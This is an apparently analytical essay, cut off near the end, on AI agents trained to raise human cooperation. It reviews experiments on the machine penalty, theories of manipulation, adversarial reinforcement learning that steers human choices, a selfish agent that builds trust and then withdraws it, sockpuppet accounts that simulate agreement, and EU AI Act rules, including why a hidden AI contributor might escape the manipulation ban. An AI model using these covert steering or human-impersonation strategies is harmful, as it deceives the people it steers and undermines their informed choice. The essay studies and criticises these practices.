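People might respond more if they could see who was giving. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, tested this by placing a confederate, an assistant posing as a participant, in groups of four. The confederate gave in all 20 rounds. After each round, everyone saw what each member, identified by number, had done. This resembles leading by example, except that a leader usually gives first and the others see the amount before they choose.

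Weber and Murnighan ran two experiments in which group members gave either all of their 60 units or none, and each contribution paid 40 units to everyone in the group. In the last 16 rounds of both experiments, people grouped with a confederate gave much more often than people in the control groups.

However, some control groups contained a person who chose to give in every or nearly every round. The researchers excluded these groups because they wanted to compare groups with and without a consistent contributor. But people may keep giving because their group is doing well, so excluding them removed some of the most cooperative control groups. Comparing against all the control groups is a better way to measure the effect of adding a generous player. The last column of this table adds the excluded groups back, using the published averages.

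| Experiment | Groups with a confederate | Control groups used in the comparison | All control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 of 16 rounds | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Second | 11.2 of 16 rounds | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The confederate's effect falls from a 37% increase in contributions to a 14% increase in the first experiment, and from nearly tripling contributions to raising them by about a quarter in the second. With 14 groups in one experiment and 20 in the other, increases this small could be due to chance, though both are still in the direction Kulkarni and Brunswicker would hope for.

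Givers also lost much less on each unit in these games. Each unit given returned two-thirds of a unit to every member, so a giver broke even if that unit led the others to give half a unit more. In Kulkarni and Brunswicker's game, each token has to lead the others to give 1.5 more. The lower break-even point helps explain why consistent contributors often earned more than people in groups without a consistent contributor.

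Weber and Murnighan also reanalyzed an older experiment in which 108 students saw only their group's total, as in Mutzner and colleagues' study. Some students gave at least something in all ten rounds. When each token returned 0.75, the others in their groups gave much more than students in other groups did. When each token returned only 0.30, they gave no more. Mutzner and colleagues' return of 0.375 is close to the lower figure, which may be another reason their generous player had so little effect. This evidence is only a correlation, since nobody assigned students to give in every round.

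The second confederate experiment also varied who the confederate was supposed to be. People gave in 12.3 of the last 16 rounds when the consistent giver was presented as a PhD student, and in 9.7 when presented as a part-time secretary. Everyone in the secretary's groups ranked the secretary as the least influential member. The giver's identity may therefore affect how much others give when people can see individual contributions, so it is risky to assume that the label "AI" would still make no difference.

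People with a confederate also reported stronger cooperative norms in this experiment. An analysis combining it with the first experiment suggested that norms accounted for part of the confederate's effect. Kulkarni and Brunswicker attribute the same kind of influence to their agent. But participants answered the questions about norms after the game, so those who had given a lot may have been describing their own behavior rather than a norm.

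### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Machines can be good at getting people to cooperate when people don't know their partner is a machine. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) paired people with a learning algorithm called S# in three repeated two-player games, using a computer interface that hid who the partner was. When players could send each other messages from a fixed list, mutual cooperation doubled, and people paired with S# did about as well as people paired with each other. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a human.

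Disclosure can undo this. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew that their partner was a machine.

One possible reason is that people expect machines to be selfish. Karpus and colleagues tested this with games that people played only once. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose. The second player picks either 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The machine cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

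Second players expected cooperation from a machine about as often as from a human (83% and 79%). But after the first player had trusted them, 75% cooperated with a human and only 34% with a machine. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with a machine. In a stag hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner lowers your own payoff, the difference was small and not statistically significant. People evidently trusted the machines and were willing to exploit them. In another game, designed to test reciprocity, they felt less guilty about exploiting a kind machine than a kind human.

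So people can hold back even when they're sure an agent will always give, and advertising its generosity could make them more tempted to exploit it.

The reaction isn't universal, though. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data.

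| Share who cooperated | With a human | With a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

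Who receives the machine's earnings also matters. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that people returned a machine's generosity more when they knew that its earnings went to a human. Earlier experiments had handled those earnings in very different ways and often told participants different things about them, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. An institution may not be a close enough substitute for a person, since people still exploited the machine in the trust game when Karpus, Krüger and colleagues told them that it earned money for an institution.

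### One machine or three

In a pair, a person who exploits a machine reduces only the machine's earnings, which hurts anybody who receives them. In a group with one machine, a person who keeps a token also reduces the other people's earnings. The temptation to exploit the machine may therefore be weaker in a group, because nobody can free ride on the machine without also free riding on the other people.

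Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, as in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's model, and the game lasted 20 rounds. All the players were human, but in some groups everyone believed their three partners were machines. This deception separates the effect of people's beliefs about machines from the effect of how machines behave.

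People who thought they were playing with machines gave less, which researchers call the machine penalty. The 95% interval for the penalty was 2.4 to 4.0 tokens per round when people saw only how much the group had produced, and 1.5 to 5.8 when they also saw what each player had given. But when people believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, they gave no less than people in groups they thought were entirely human.

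Part of the penalty may come from people reacting to each other. All four members thought they were among machines, so if each started by giving a little less, the others saw a lower total and had a reason to cut back too. This could make the final gap larger than the initial cut any of them made.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the AI label may not have mattered because participants saw only the group total and couldn't tell what the AI had given. They also point out that most of the group members were people. The second explanation fits Makovi and colleagues' results better, since the penalty appeared there even when participants saw only group totals, as long as all their partners were supposed to be machines.

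| Partners people believed were machines | What people could see | Did they give less? |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | Group result only | Yes |
| Three of three | Each contribution | Yes |
| One or two of three | Group result only | No clear difference |
| One of three | Each contribution | Not tested in either study |

The untested case is the most relevant to an agent meant to nudge others by example. Visibility could help, as with Weber and Murnighan's confederates, or it could draw attention to a machine that people feel free to exploit. Shirado and Christakis's link-cutting bots still raised cooperation when people knew they were bots, but they also gave people a way to avoid defectors.

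Makovi and colleagues also let players pay to reward or punish each other. Either option alone raised contributions, but only having both removed the machine penalty. People rewarded supposed machines less often than humans (47% versus 73% of the time when only rewards were available). After receiving two or three rewards from supposed machines, people tended to give a bit less in the next round, as if testing how little they could get away with. They did not do this when punishment was also possible. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

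### Partners that talk

Language models can explain what they intend to do, which earlier bots mostly couldn't. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before every choice. Some people played with other humans, and the rest played with language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair models gave slightly more weight to their own interests than to the common interest.

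People cooperated about as much with the fair models as with humans, even though they knew they were playing with machines. They cooperated significantly less with the models that always cooperated, and less still with the selfish ones. The results were essentially the same when the researchers didn't say whether partners were human. This suggests that people cooperated less with the always-cooperative models at least partly because of how the models behaved, rather than only because they knew they were machines.

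Older experiments with people found something similar. Weber and Murnighan describe a 1965 study by Lave in which an unconditional cooperator won cooperation early on, but lost it as participants realized that nothing they did would provoke retaliation. They argue that larger groups are different, because a consistent contributor can influence what several people see as normal behavior.

The fair models sometimes broke promises to cooperate, and occasional breaches were associated with more human cooperation. But the three kinds of model also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated, and any of these differences could explain the association. People who played with the fair models also expected other participants to cooperate more. Those expectations were the strongest predictor of whether someone cooperated, but participants reported them only after playing.

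In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), most of the 234 participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The model nearly always started by cooperating, rarely defected first and usually copied the person's previous move.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
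| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each round | 85% |
| Human, chat before each round | About 77% |

When people could talk, they cooperated no less with the model than with a human. They cooperated slightly more with the model, but the difference was of borderline significance and faded in later games. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15% with a human. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat. These estimates are uncertain because people cooperated so often that it is hard to tell who would always cooperate and who would have retaliated.

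The silent version most resembles an agent that influences people only through its actions. A player earned 30 points per round for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, and 37 for defecting against a cooperator. Against a partner that copies your last move, always cooperating earns about 150 points over an average game of five rounds, while always defecting earns about 105. Cooperation was therefore the better choice even for a selfish person, yet people chose it only half the time until the model could talk to them. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test a silent human partner, so a person who behaved as reliably as the model might have drawn no more cooperation.

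## When steering a group toward cooperation is manipulation

People often cooperate less once they know that their partner is a machine. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants cooperated less in five games when they knew that ChatGPT had made the other player's decision. A designer who wants as much cooperation as possible therefore has a reason to hide that the agent is a machine, and perhaps to hide its purpose too. Many philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe their agent as acting with an "invisible hand," though they don't discuss manipulation.

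### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to think about, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. They disagree about what else defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups. They define manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning (as subliminal advertising would if it worked), as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure, such as nagging, that is too weak to be coercion.

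*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. Persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when somebody is arguing with or threatening them. Deception is one kind of manipulation, and playing on desires or mental shortcuts is another. Susser et al. don't object to nutrition labels, which are visible and help people think, but they suspect that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it relies on a bias that people don't notice.

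The main problem with this definition is that people often manipulate each other openly, for example with guilt trips. For this reason, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a requirement. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. This reply doesn't explain nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't trying to hide anything.

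*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) instead defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's mind fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should fit the situation. Noggle's 2025 theory extends this to pressure by treating manipulation as a way of causing mistakes, including giving in against one's better judgment.

Sunstein, who helped popularize nudges, doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday meaning of "manipulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he still thinks a rough definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

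Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking whether training rewarded the system for influencing people, whether it does so systematically, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. When people know about the influence, they call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. This distinction is too simple, because it would count a guilt trip that someone notices and resents as coercion.

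But it raises the question of what people need to know. Members of a group might know that one player is a machine but not how much it gave. They might know how much it gave but not what rule it follows, or that its designers trained it to raise the other players' contributions. Carroll and colleagues don't think there is a general answer as to which of these facts matter.

Influence is harder to notice when it keeps changing. Yeung (2016) introduced the term *'hypernudge'* for nudging that uses large amounts of data, which Carroll and colleagues describe as dynamic and pervasive. Anybody can inspect a cafeteria counter because it looks the same to everyone, but a digital platform can show each user something different and adjust it as it collects more data about them. A nudging agent that adapted to each group would do this on a smaller scale.

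### The argument against a nudging agent

These ideas support an argument with four premises:

1. Designers train the agent to change people's choices.
2. It changes them by a route that people don't notice or wouldn't endorse.
3. Influence of that kind is manipulation.
4. Good results don't by themselves excuse manipulation.

If all four are true, an 8% rise in contributions isn't enough to justify putting such an agent in a group of people.

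*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) answers the objection that a machine can't manipulate anyone because it can't intend anything. It argues that the intent can come from the designers or from the purpose of the product, and that it may be enough if someone should have foreseen the effect. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a mind, a system intends something if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective.

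The nudging agent has a clear incentive to change others' choices, because its reward depends only on what they give and it has no other way to raise it. A video site's algorithm, by contrast, can get more clicks without changing people, by finding videos they already want to watch. Carroll and colleagues discuss training systems to ignore their own effects on people, but a nudging agent trained this way would have nothing to learn.

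A defender could also say that everyone in a group influences everyone else, and that this agent is just good at it. People defend nudges in a similar way, by pointing out that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out the door on the way to the interview. Deliberate influence needs its own justification, though one is often easy to find. A program that chooses math exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. So the first premise is true but proves little, and the argument depends mostly on how the agent influences people.

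### Isn't this just leadership?

Good leaders give first. Someone who starts picking up litter on her street may hope that her neighbors will join in. Few people would call her manipulative for keeping that hope to herself, because the neighbors can see what she is doing and decide for themselves.

People can learn less from a machine's example than from a person's. A person who gives 20 tokens gives up money they could have kept, so the others can reasonably conclude that this person trusts the group or thinks the project is worth paying for. The trained agent's giving is not evidence of either, because its reward doesn't depend on its own payoff. People who think the agent is human may therefore draw a false conclusion, which is the kind of faulty belief that Noggle's definition covers. But they are right to believe that the tokens are in the pool.

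The comparison with leadership also assumes that people can see the leader. Mutzner and colleagues' participants saw only their group's total, so they couldn't tell who was raising it. That looks like hidden influence, but the total was accurate, and people who gave more because it was high knew what they were responding to.

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts an influence as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Designers could test for this by telling people about the agent and checking whether it still raises contributions. Shirado and Christakis's link-cutting bots passed a similar test, since they still worked on people who knew about them. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because people who learn that a partner is a machine may decide to exploit it, and that wouldn't show that they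 had been tricked into giving before.

### It depends on why people cooperate

Even hidden influence may not be manipulation if it gives people a good reason to act. Whether a generous agent provides such a reason depends on why people give more when others do, and researchers who study conditional cooperation disagree about this.

| Why people give more when others do | What the agent's giving does | Is it manipulation? |
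|---|---|---|
| They follow a norm of matching others when it helps the group | Gives them a reason to contribute | Probably not, if they know who is giving |
| They wrongly believe that matching earns them more | Takes advantage of their mistake | Probably, if the designers know this |
| They repeat whatever earned them enough | Conditions them through their earnings | Yes, if manipulation means bypassing reason |

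Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulated players fit the last row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions behavioral conditioning, along with hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as a clear case of bypassing reason, at least if these techniques work as well as people imagine. This is a problem for anyone defending the agent. If people resemble the simulated players, the agent should work on them as it did in the simulations, but by conditioning them. If people instead follow a norm, the agent looks much more like a leader, but the simulations are then a poor guide to what it would achieve.

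Some influence bypasses reasoning without being manipulative, however. Graphic warnings about texting while driving may contain no new information, and few people object to them. Dressing up for a job interview makes a good impression but gives little evidence about the candidate.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues instead that manipulators don't care whether their methods show people a reason to act. By this criterion, the nudging agent would be manipulative in all three rows, because its training rewards contributions whatever the reason behind them. The criterion seems too broad, since it implies that a charity that chose between letters only by how much money they raised would be manipulating its donors even if the winning letter was completely honest.

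### Do good results excuse it?

Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right.

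Benefits are not all that matters, since people still argue about whether helpful nudges are manipulative. A common middle position is that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Susser and colleagues take this view of the cafeteria, where a benefit to diners might justify the harm to their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, however, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

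The middle position implies that designers should use an honest method if it works about as well as the alternative. Players earned about as much under Koster and colleagues' simple rule, which they read in advance, as under the first trained planner. Nobody has made that comparison for an agent that only contributes. Until someone does, the fact that a hidden agent raises contributions is a weak defense for hiding it, because an announced agent might raise them too.

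### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five machines that all try to raise other people's contributions, at least at first.

| What the machine does | Is its influence hidden? | Does it cause a mistake? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly gives first | No | Only if people misunderstand the game | Honest example |
| Gives first while passing as a person | Partly | Yes, about who is giving and why | Manipulation, if people care who is giving |
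| Reports false averages | Yes | Yes, about what others give | Deception |
| Openly pays for cooperation | No | No | Incentive |
| Gets people to give, then withdraws its own giving | The plan is | Yes, about what will happen next | Manipulation, if it planned to withdraw |

Passing a machine off as a person matters more in some settings than in others. In groups of one machine and three people, labeling the machine "AI" has made no clear difference to how much people give. In pairs, the label often makes a large difference. Hiding the machine's identity is the same lie in both settings, but in a pair it may be the only reason someone cooperates.

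Reporting false averages is the easiest case to condemn. The lie is tempting because telling people that everyone else is generous may make them more generous. Fischbacher and Gächter's average schedule suggests that they would still give less than the reported average. If the screen says that the others give 16 tokens on average, a person who follows the schedule gives about 7.8. The false average could become true only if people matched others' contributions exactly.

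Paying people to cooperate is different because it changes what they gain from cooperating. Claudia Mills, another philosopher, uses "manipulation" only for influence on a person's attitudes, not their circumstances. An open offer of payment changes people's circumstances in her sense, and they can think about it and turn it down. Yang and colleagues' method is harder to classify because, if it were used on people, they would see the payment but not the calculation of how it would change what they learn.

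### Simulated agreement

An operator can also create a false impression without reporting a false number. Susser and colleagues mention the bandwagon effect, in which people favor a choice because others seem to have made it. A network of AI accounts could produce this effect by making one operator look like many independent people.

Suppose one operator secretly controls three of the four players in Fischbacher and Gächter's game and has each of them give all 20 tokens every round. The fourth player, the only real person, correctly sees that the others give 20 on average. If this person follows the average contribution schedule, they would give about 9.5 tokens, compared with 1.7 in a group of four ordinary players whose contributions have settled. The numbers on the screen are all accurate, but they give the false impression that three separate people decided to give.

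Running several accounts also lets an operator set an example without losing tokens. An operator with one account loses 0.6 tokens for every token it gives, but one with three accounts gains 0.2 because each account gets back 0.4. The person also benefits in this example, ending the round with about 38 tokens instead of the 20 they would have if nobody gave.

The public goods game somewhat limits a single agent's dishonesty because the agent has to put real tokens in the pool, and people receive their share even if they misjudge its motives. A crowd of accounts in an online discussion has no such limit, because it can say that everyone is donating, or that everyone has stopped, without contributing anything.

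### Machines trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that reinforcement learning can find ways to steer real people. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task, then trained a second program, the "adversary", to push this simulated person toward a chosen goal. They then tested the adversary on new participants.

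In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but people chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time. The adversary mostly put rewards on that square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one. As a result, the rewards people saw were real but gave them a misleading picture of where the rewards were.

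In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about what each person did. The average number of mistakes in 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect is small, but it shows that a machine can steer people without adapting to them individually.

The third task, a ten-round trust game, is the most relevant to cooperation. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any of them to the machine. The amount sent tripled, and the machine chose how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one machine to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

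The selfish machine began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than a machine that repaid at random. This is the fifth case from the table. Nobody programmed the strategy into the machine, which learned it because people in the training data generally sent more after a high repayment.

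The fair machine also started by building trust, because it needed larger investments to equalize earnings. If a person sends 4 units and keeps 16, the machine has only 12, so the person is ahead even if the machine returns nothing. If the person sends 10, the machine has 30 and can return a third of it, which leaves both with 20. The fair machine left a smaller gap between players than the random machine did.

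A person who saw only the first few generous repayments might not be able to tell the two machines apart, which makes it hard to judge a nudging agent by its early behavior. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent also gives a lot early and less later, although it isn't rewarded for profiting from the change. To tell whether an agent is leading people or conning them, an observer would need to know what its designers rewarded or watch until the end. Carroll and colleagues warn that training over long periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate.

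An adversary's influence also depends on the model of people used to train it. An adversary trained on people's choices got a simulated person to choose its preferred square 76% of the time. One trained on a standard Q-learning algorithm succeeded 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained their agent on simulated aspiration learners, so it might have much less influence on real people, whether helpful or harmful.

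### Detecting the influence

George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, studied adversaries in the same two non-social tasks, using very small neural networks that are easier to interpret. They found that the adversaries pushed people from one choice to the next and also changed the preference people drifted back to when a choice earned nothing. About 36% of people resisted, and a person's behavior beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be (correlation −0.60).

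One proposed audit fits a small network to each user's history and flags users whose preferences drift outside the normal range. This could help catch a company that secretly steers its customers. It would be less useful for judging a nudging agent, because an agent that made people more cooperative would presumably trigger the same flag. The audit can detect unusual change, but someone still has to decide whether people had good reasons to change.

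Conversation gives machines another way to steer people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person toward an objective that the system hides from them. It cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during ordinary conversations about advice, at least in the short term. Talking greatly increased cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with GPT-5.2. An agent that could talk would probably nudge people more effectively than one that only contributes, but it would also have many more ways to mislead them.

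### Who pays for the cooperation

An agent can raise a group's contributions and still divide the benefits badly. In the earlier example, two contributors and a low giver follow the aspiration learning rule without random variation. The table shows what everyone earns in round 8 under three versions of the agent.

| What the agent does | Each contributor | Low giver | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
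| Always gives its whole token | 1.24 | 2.03 | 1.04 |
| Gives for seven rounds, then stops | 0.84 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A generous agent makes all three others better off, but the low giver gains more than twice as much as each contributor. The contributors do most of the giving the agent encourages, and the low giver receives a share of it.

If the agent stops giving after seven rounds, the contributors earn less in round 8 than they would have if it had never given anything. They are still giving 0.8 tokens each, a habit they formed while the agent was contributing its share. They still earn more over the whole game, because the agent's early gifts are worth more than these later losses. A player who gave less at the start and kept more at the end could leave them worse off.

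Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. By this definition, the agent in the table that stops giving harms the contributors in round 8, compared with an agent that never gave, but helps them over the whole game. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's rewards ignore earnings, so they reflect neither effect.

Real groups can be unequal in the same direction. Under McKee and colleagues' trained planner, defectors earned at least as much as cooperators. The planner also kept inequality low across the whole group, so cooperators were not left far behind. But people who accepted its suggestions and kept cooperating bore part of the burden of its lenient treatment of everyone else. An increase in the group's earnings doesn't show whether those people would have agreed to this.

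People outside the group can lose as well. In a price cartel, each firm keeps its prices high as long as the others do, even though it could gain by undercutting them. The firms are conditional cooperators, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. In the four-player game, each token contributed raises the group's total payoff by 0.6. If it also reduced outsiders' total payoff by more than 0.6, every extra contribution would do more harm than good.

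A nudging agent would still learn to encourage those contributions, because its reward would be the same. The other players might not stop it either, because a cartel helps its members, and Fallucchi and colleagues' strong conditional cooperators matched others when doing so helped their own group.

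## Consent, disclosure and law

Rewarding an agent for raising contributions doesn't restrict it to methods the other players would accept, so the people who run it have to set the limits. They can tell players about the agent, let them turn down its suggestions, or let them decide whether to have it at all. European Union law now requires part of this.

### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that an agent is present, so that they don't mistake its giving for a sign that another person trusts the group. But they still won't know what the agent is for, and disclosure may reduce cooperation, because people often cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. A voluntary rule would probably fail in the most important cases, because the operators with the most to lose from disclosure have the strongest reason to avoid it.

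Disclosure could also include the agent's aim. An honest notice about Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent would explain that its designers rewarded it for how much the other players give, regardless of what those players earn. Players could then ignore its example, or follow it because they like the goal. They still couldn't predict what it would do in round 15, and the operator might not know either, because nobody wrote the agent's policy down as a rule. Koster and colleagues avoided this problem by turning their planner's behavior into a formula that players could read in advance.

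People could reject suggestions from McKee and colleagues' planner. That right protects the person who receives a suggestion from unwanted changes, but it doesn't protect others whom the change affects. In Shirado and Christakis's similar game, one person could cut a link without the consent of the neighbor at the other end. An agent that only contributes makes no suggestions to refuse, and people can't return the 0.4 tokens it adds to their payoff. The closest equivalent to refusal would be the option to join a group without the agent.

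Voting on the mechanism can change what selfish players want. In the four-player game, a selfish player who chooses alone keeps its token. If the group votes on a rule that makes everybody give, the same player votes for it, because its payoff is 1.6 if everybody gives and 1 if nobody does.

A majority can also vote to exploit someone. Suppose three players pass a rule that all four must give but only those three share the pool. The three each get a third of 6.4 tokens, or about 2.13, and the fourth gets nothing. A right to opt out solves this. The fourth player keeps its token and earns 1, while the others put in 3 tokens, share 4.8 and get 1.6 each, the same as if all four had given and shared equally. Voting and the right to refuse therefore work better together. Neither protects outsiders, such as the customers of a price cartel.

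### The ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 5 bans the most harmful kinds of manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, and the ban applies only if all of them hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
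2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behavior, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behavior causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't require intent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to deceive through reinforcement learning because deception improves its performance. So an operator can't avoid the ban by arguing that the agent found its strategy by itself.

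Material distortion means a substantial effect on behavior, beyond lawful persuasion. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behavior. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalized.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, whether small harms accumulate and whether the victims are vulnerable. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are large, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

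### Why a hidden contributor may escape the ban

In a hypothetical online community, members pay for the server with monthly donations. A company adds an AI account that passes as an ordinary member and donates early each month. The company has trained the account to get the others to give more, and the average donation rises from €5.00 to €5.40, the same 8% increase as in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulations.

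The first condition clearly holds. The second probably does too if the account has an invented human profile, because presenting false information to influence people counts as a deceptive technique. An account that donates without claiming to be anyone is harder to classify. The company could point out that the donations are real and the totals accurate, but this isn't a complete defense, because under the consumer law that the Commission uses as a guide, even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

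The third condition is doubtful. Members know what they are giving and what the server does for them, and an average increase of 40 cents looks like a minor influence. But the same average could come from one member in 50 giving €20 more, and that person's behavior might be materially distorted.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Most members lose very little and get a better-funded server in return, and even the one who gives €20 more probably hasn't suffered significant harm. The account therefore most likely falls outside the ban, even though it deceives people.

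An agent isn't exempt from the ban just because it serves a public good. The ban covers harm to any person or group, and its wording has no provision for offsetting one person's losses with the group's gains. If the account deceived a member into donating their rent money, the ban could apply even if all of it went to the server. Harm to outsiders also counts, so an agent that used the same deception to hold a price cartel together would be more likely to violate the ban than one that funded a server.

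### What operators have to disclose

Article 50 requires disclosure whether or not anyone suffers harm. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name, so the company in the example is a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover bots on social networks. Interaction can consist of actions as well as words, so an agent that observes contributions and responds with its own is probably covered. The company would have to identify its account as an AI no later than a member's first interaction with it. A line in the terms and conditions or a general statement that the site uses AI isn't enough. Fines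 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This helps guard against an operator that runs several accounts to simulate agreement. Three accounts labeled "AI" may still look like three independent donors, but not if all three name the same company. Article 50 doesn't require the company to hold a vote, let members refuse the agent's influence or reveal what it trained the agent to do.

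The duty also has gaps:

- Recommender systems generally don't count as interacting directly with people, so a planner that suggests links might not need a label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations.
- The Act doesn't cover simple rule-based programs. A one-line program that always donates might not need a label, while a trained agent that behaved identically would.
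- If members see only the group's total, a company could argue that nobody interacts with its agent directly.

Both the ban and the disclosure duty apply as of early December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the wording or dates of either.

| Provision | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | February 2, 2025 | None |
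| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | December 2, 2026 | Added |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Postponed |

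The high-risk rules could matter for a planner that decides who receives public assistance, but probably not for an ordinary member of an online community.

The disclosure guidelines that the European Commission published in July were not yet official. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made them applicable only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, has 23 language versions, covering every official EU language except Romanian. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

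### The Reddit experiment

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. For example, the European Commission says that a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation doesn't have to disclose the AI. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, but in a case from 2025, ethics review failed to prevent an experiment that many people considered plainly wrong.

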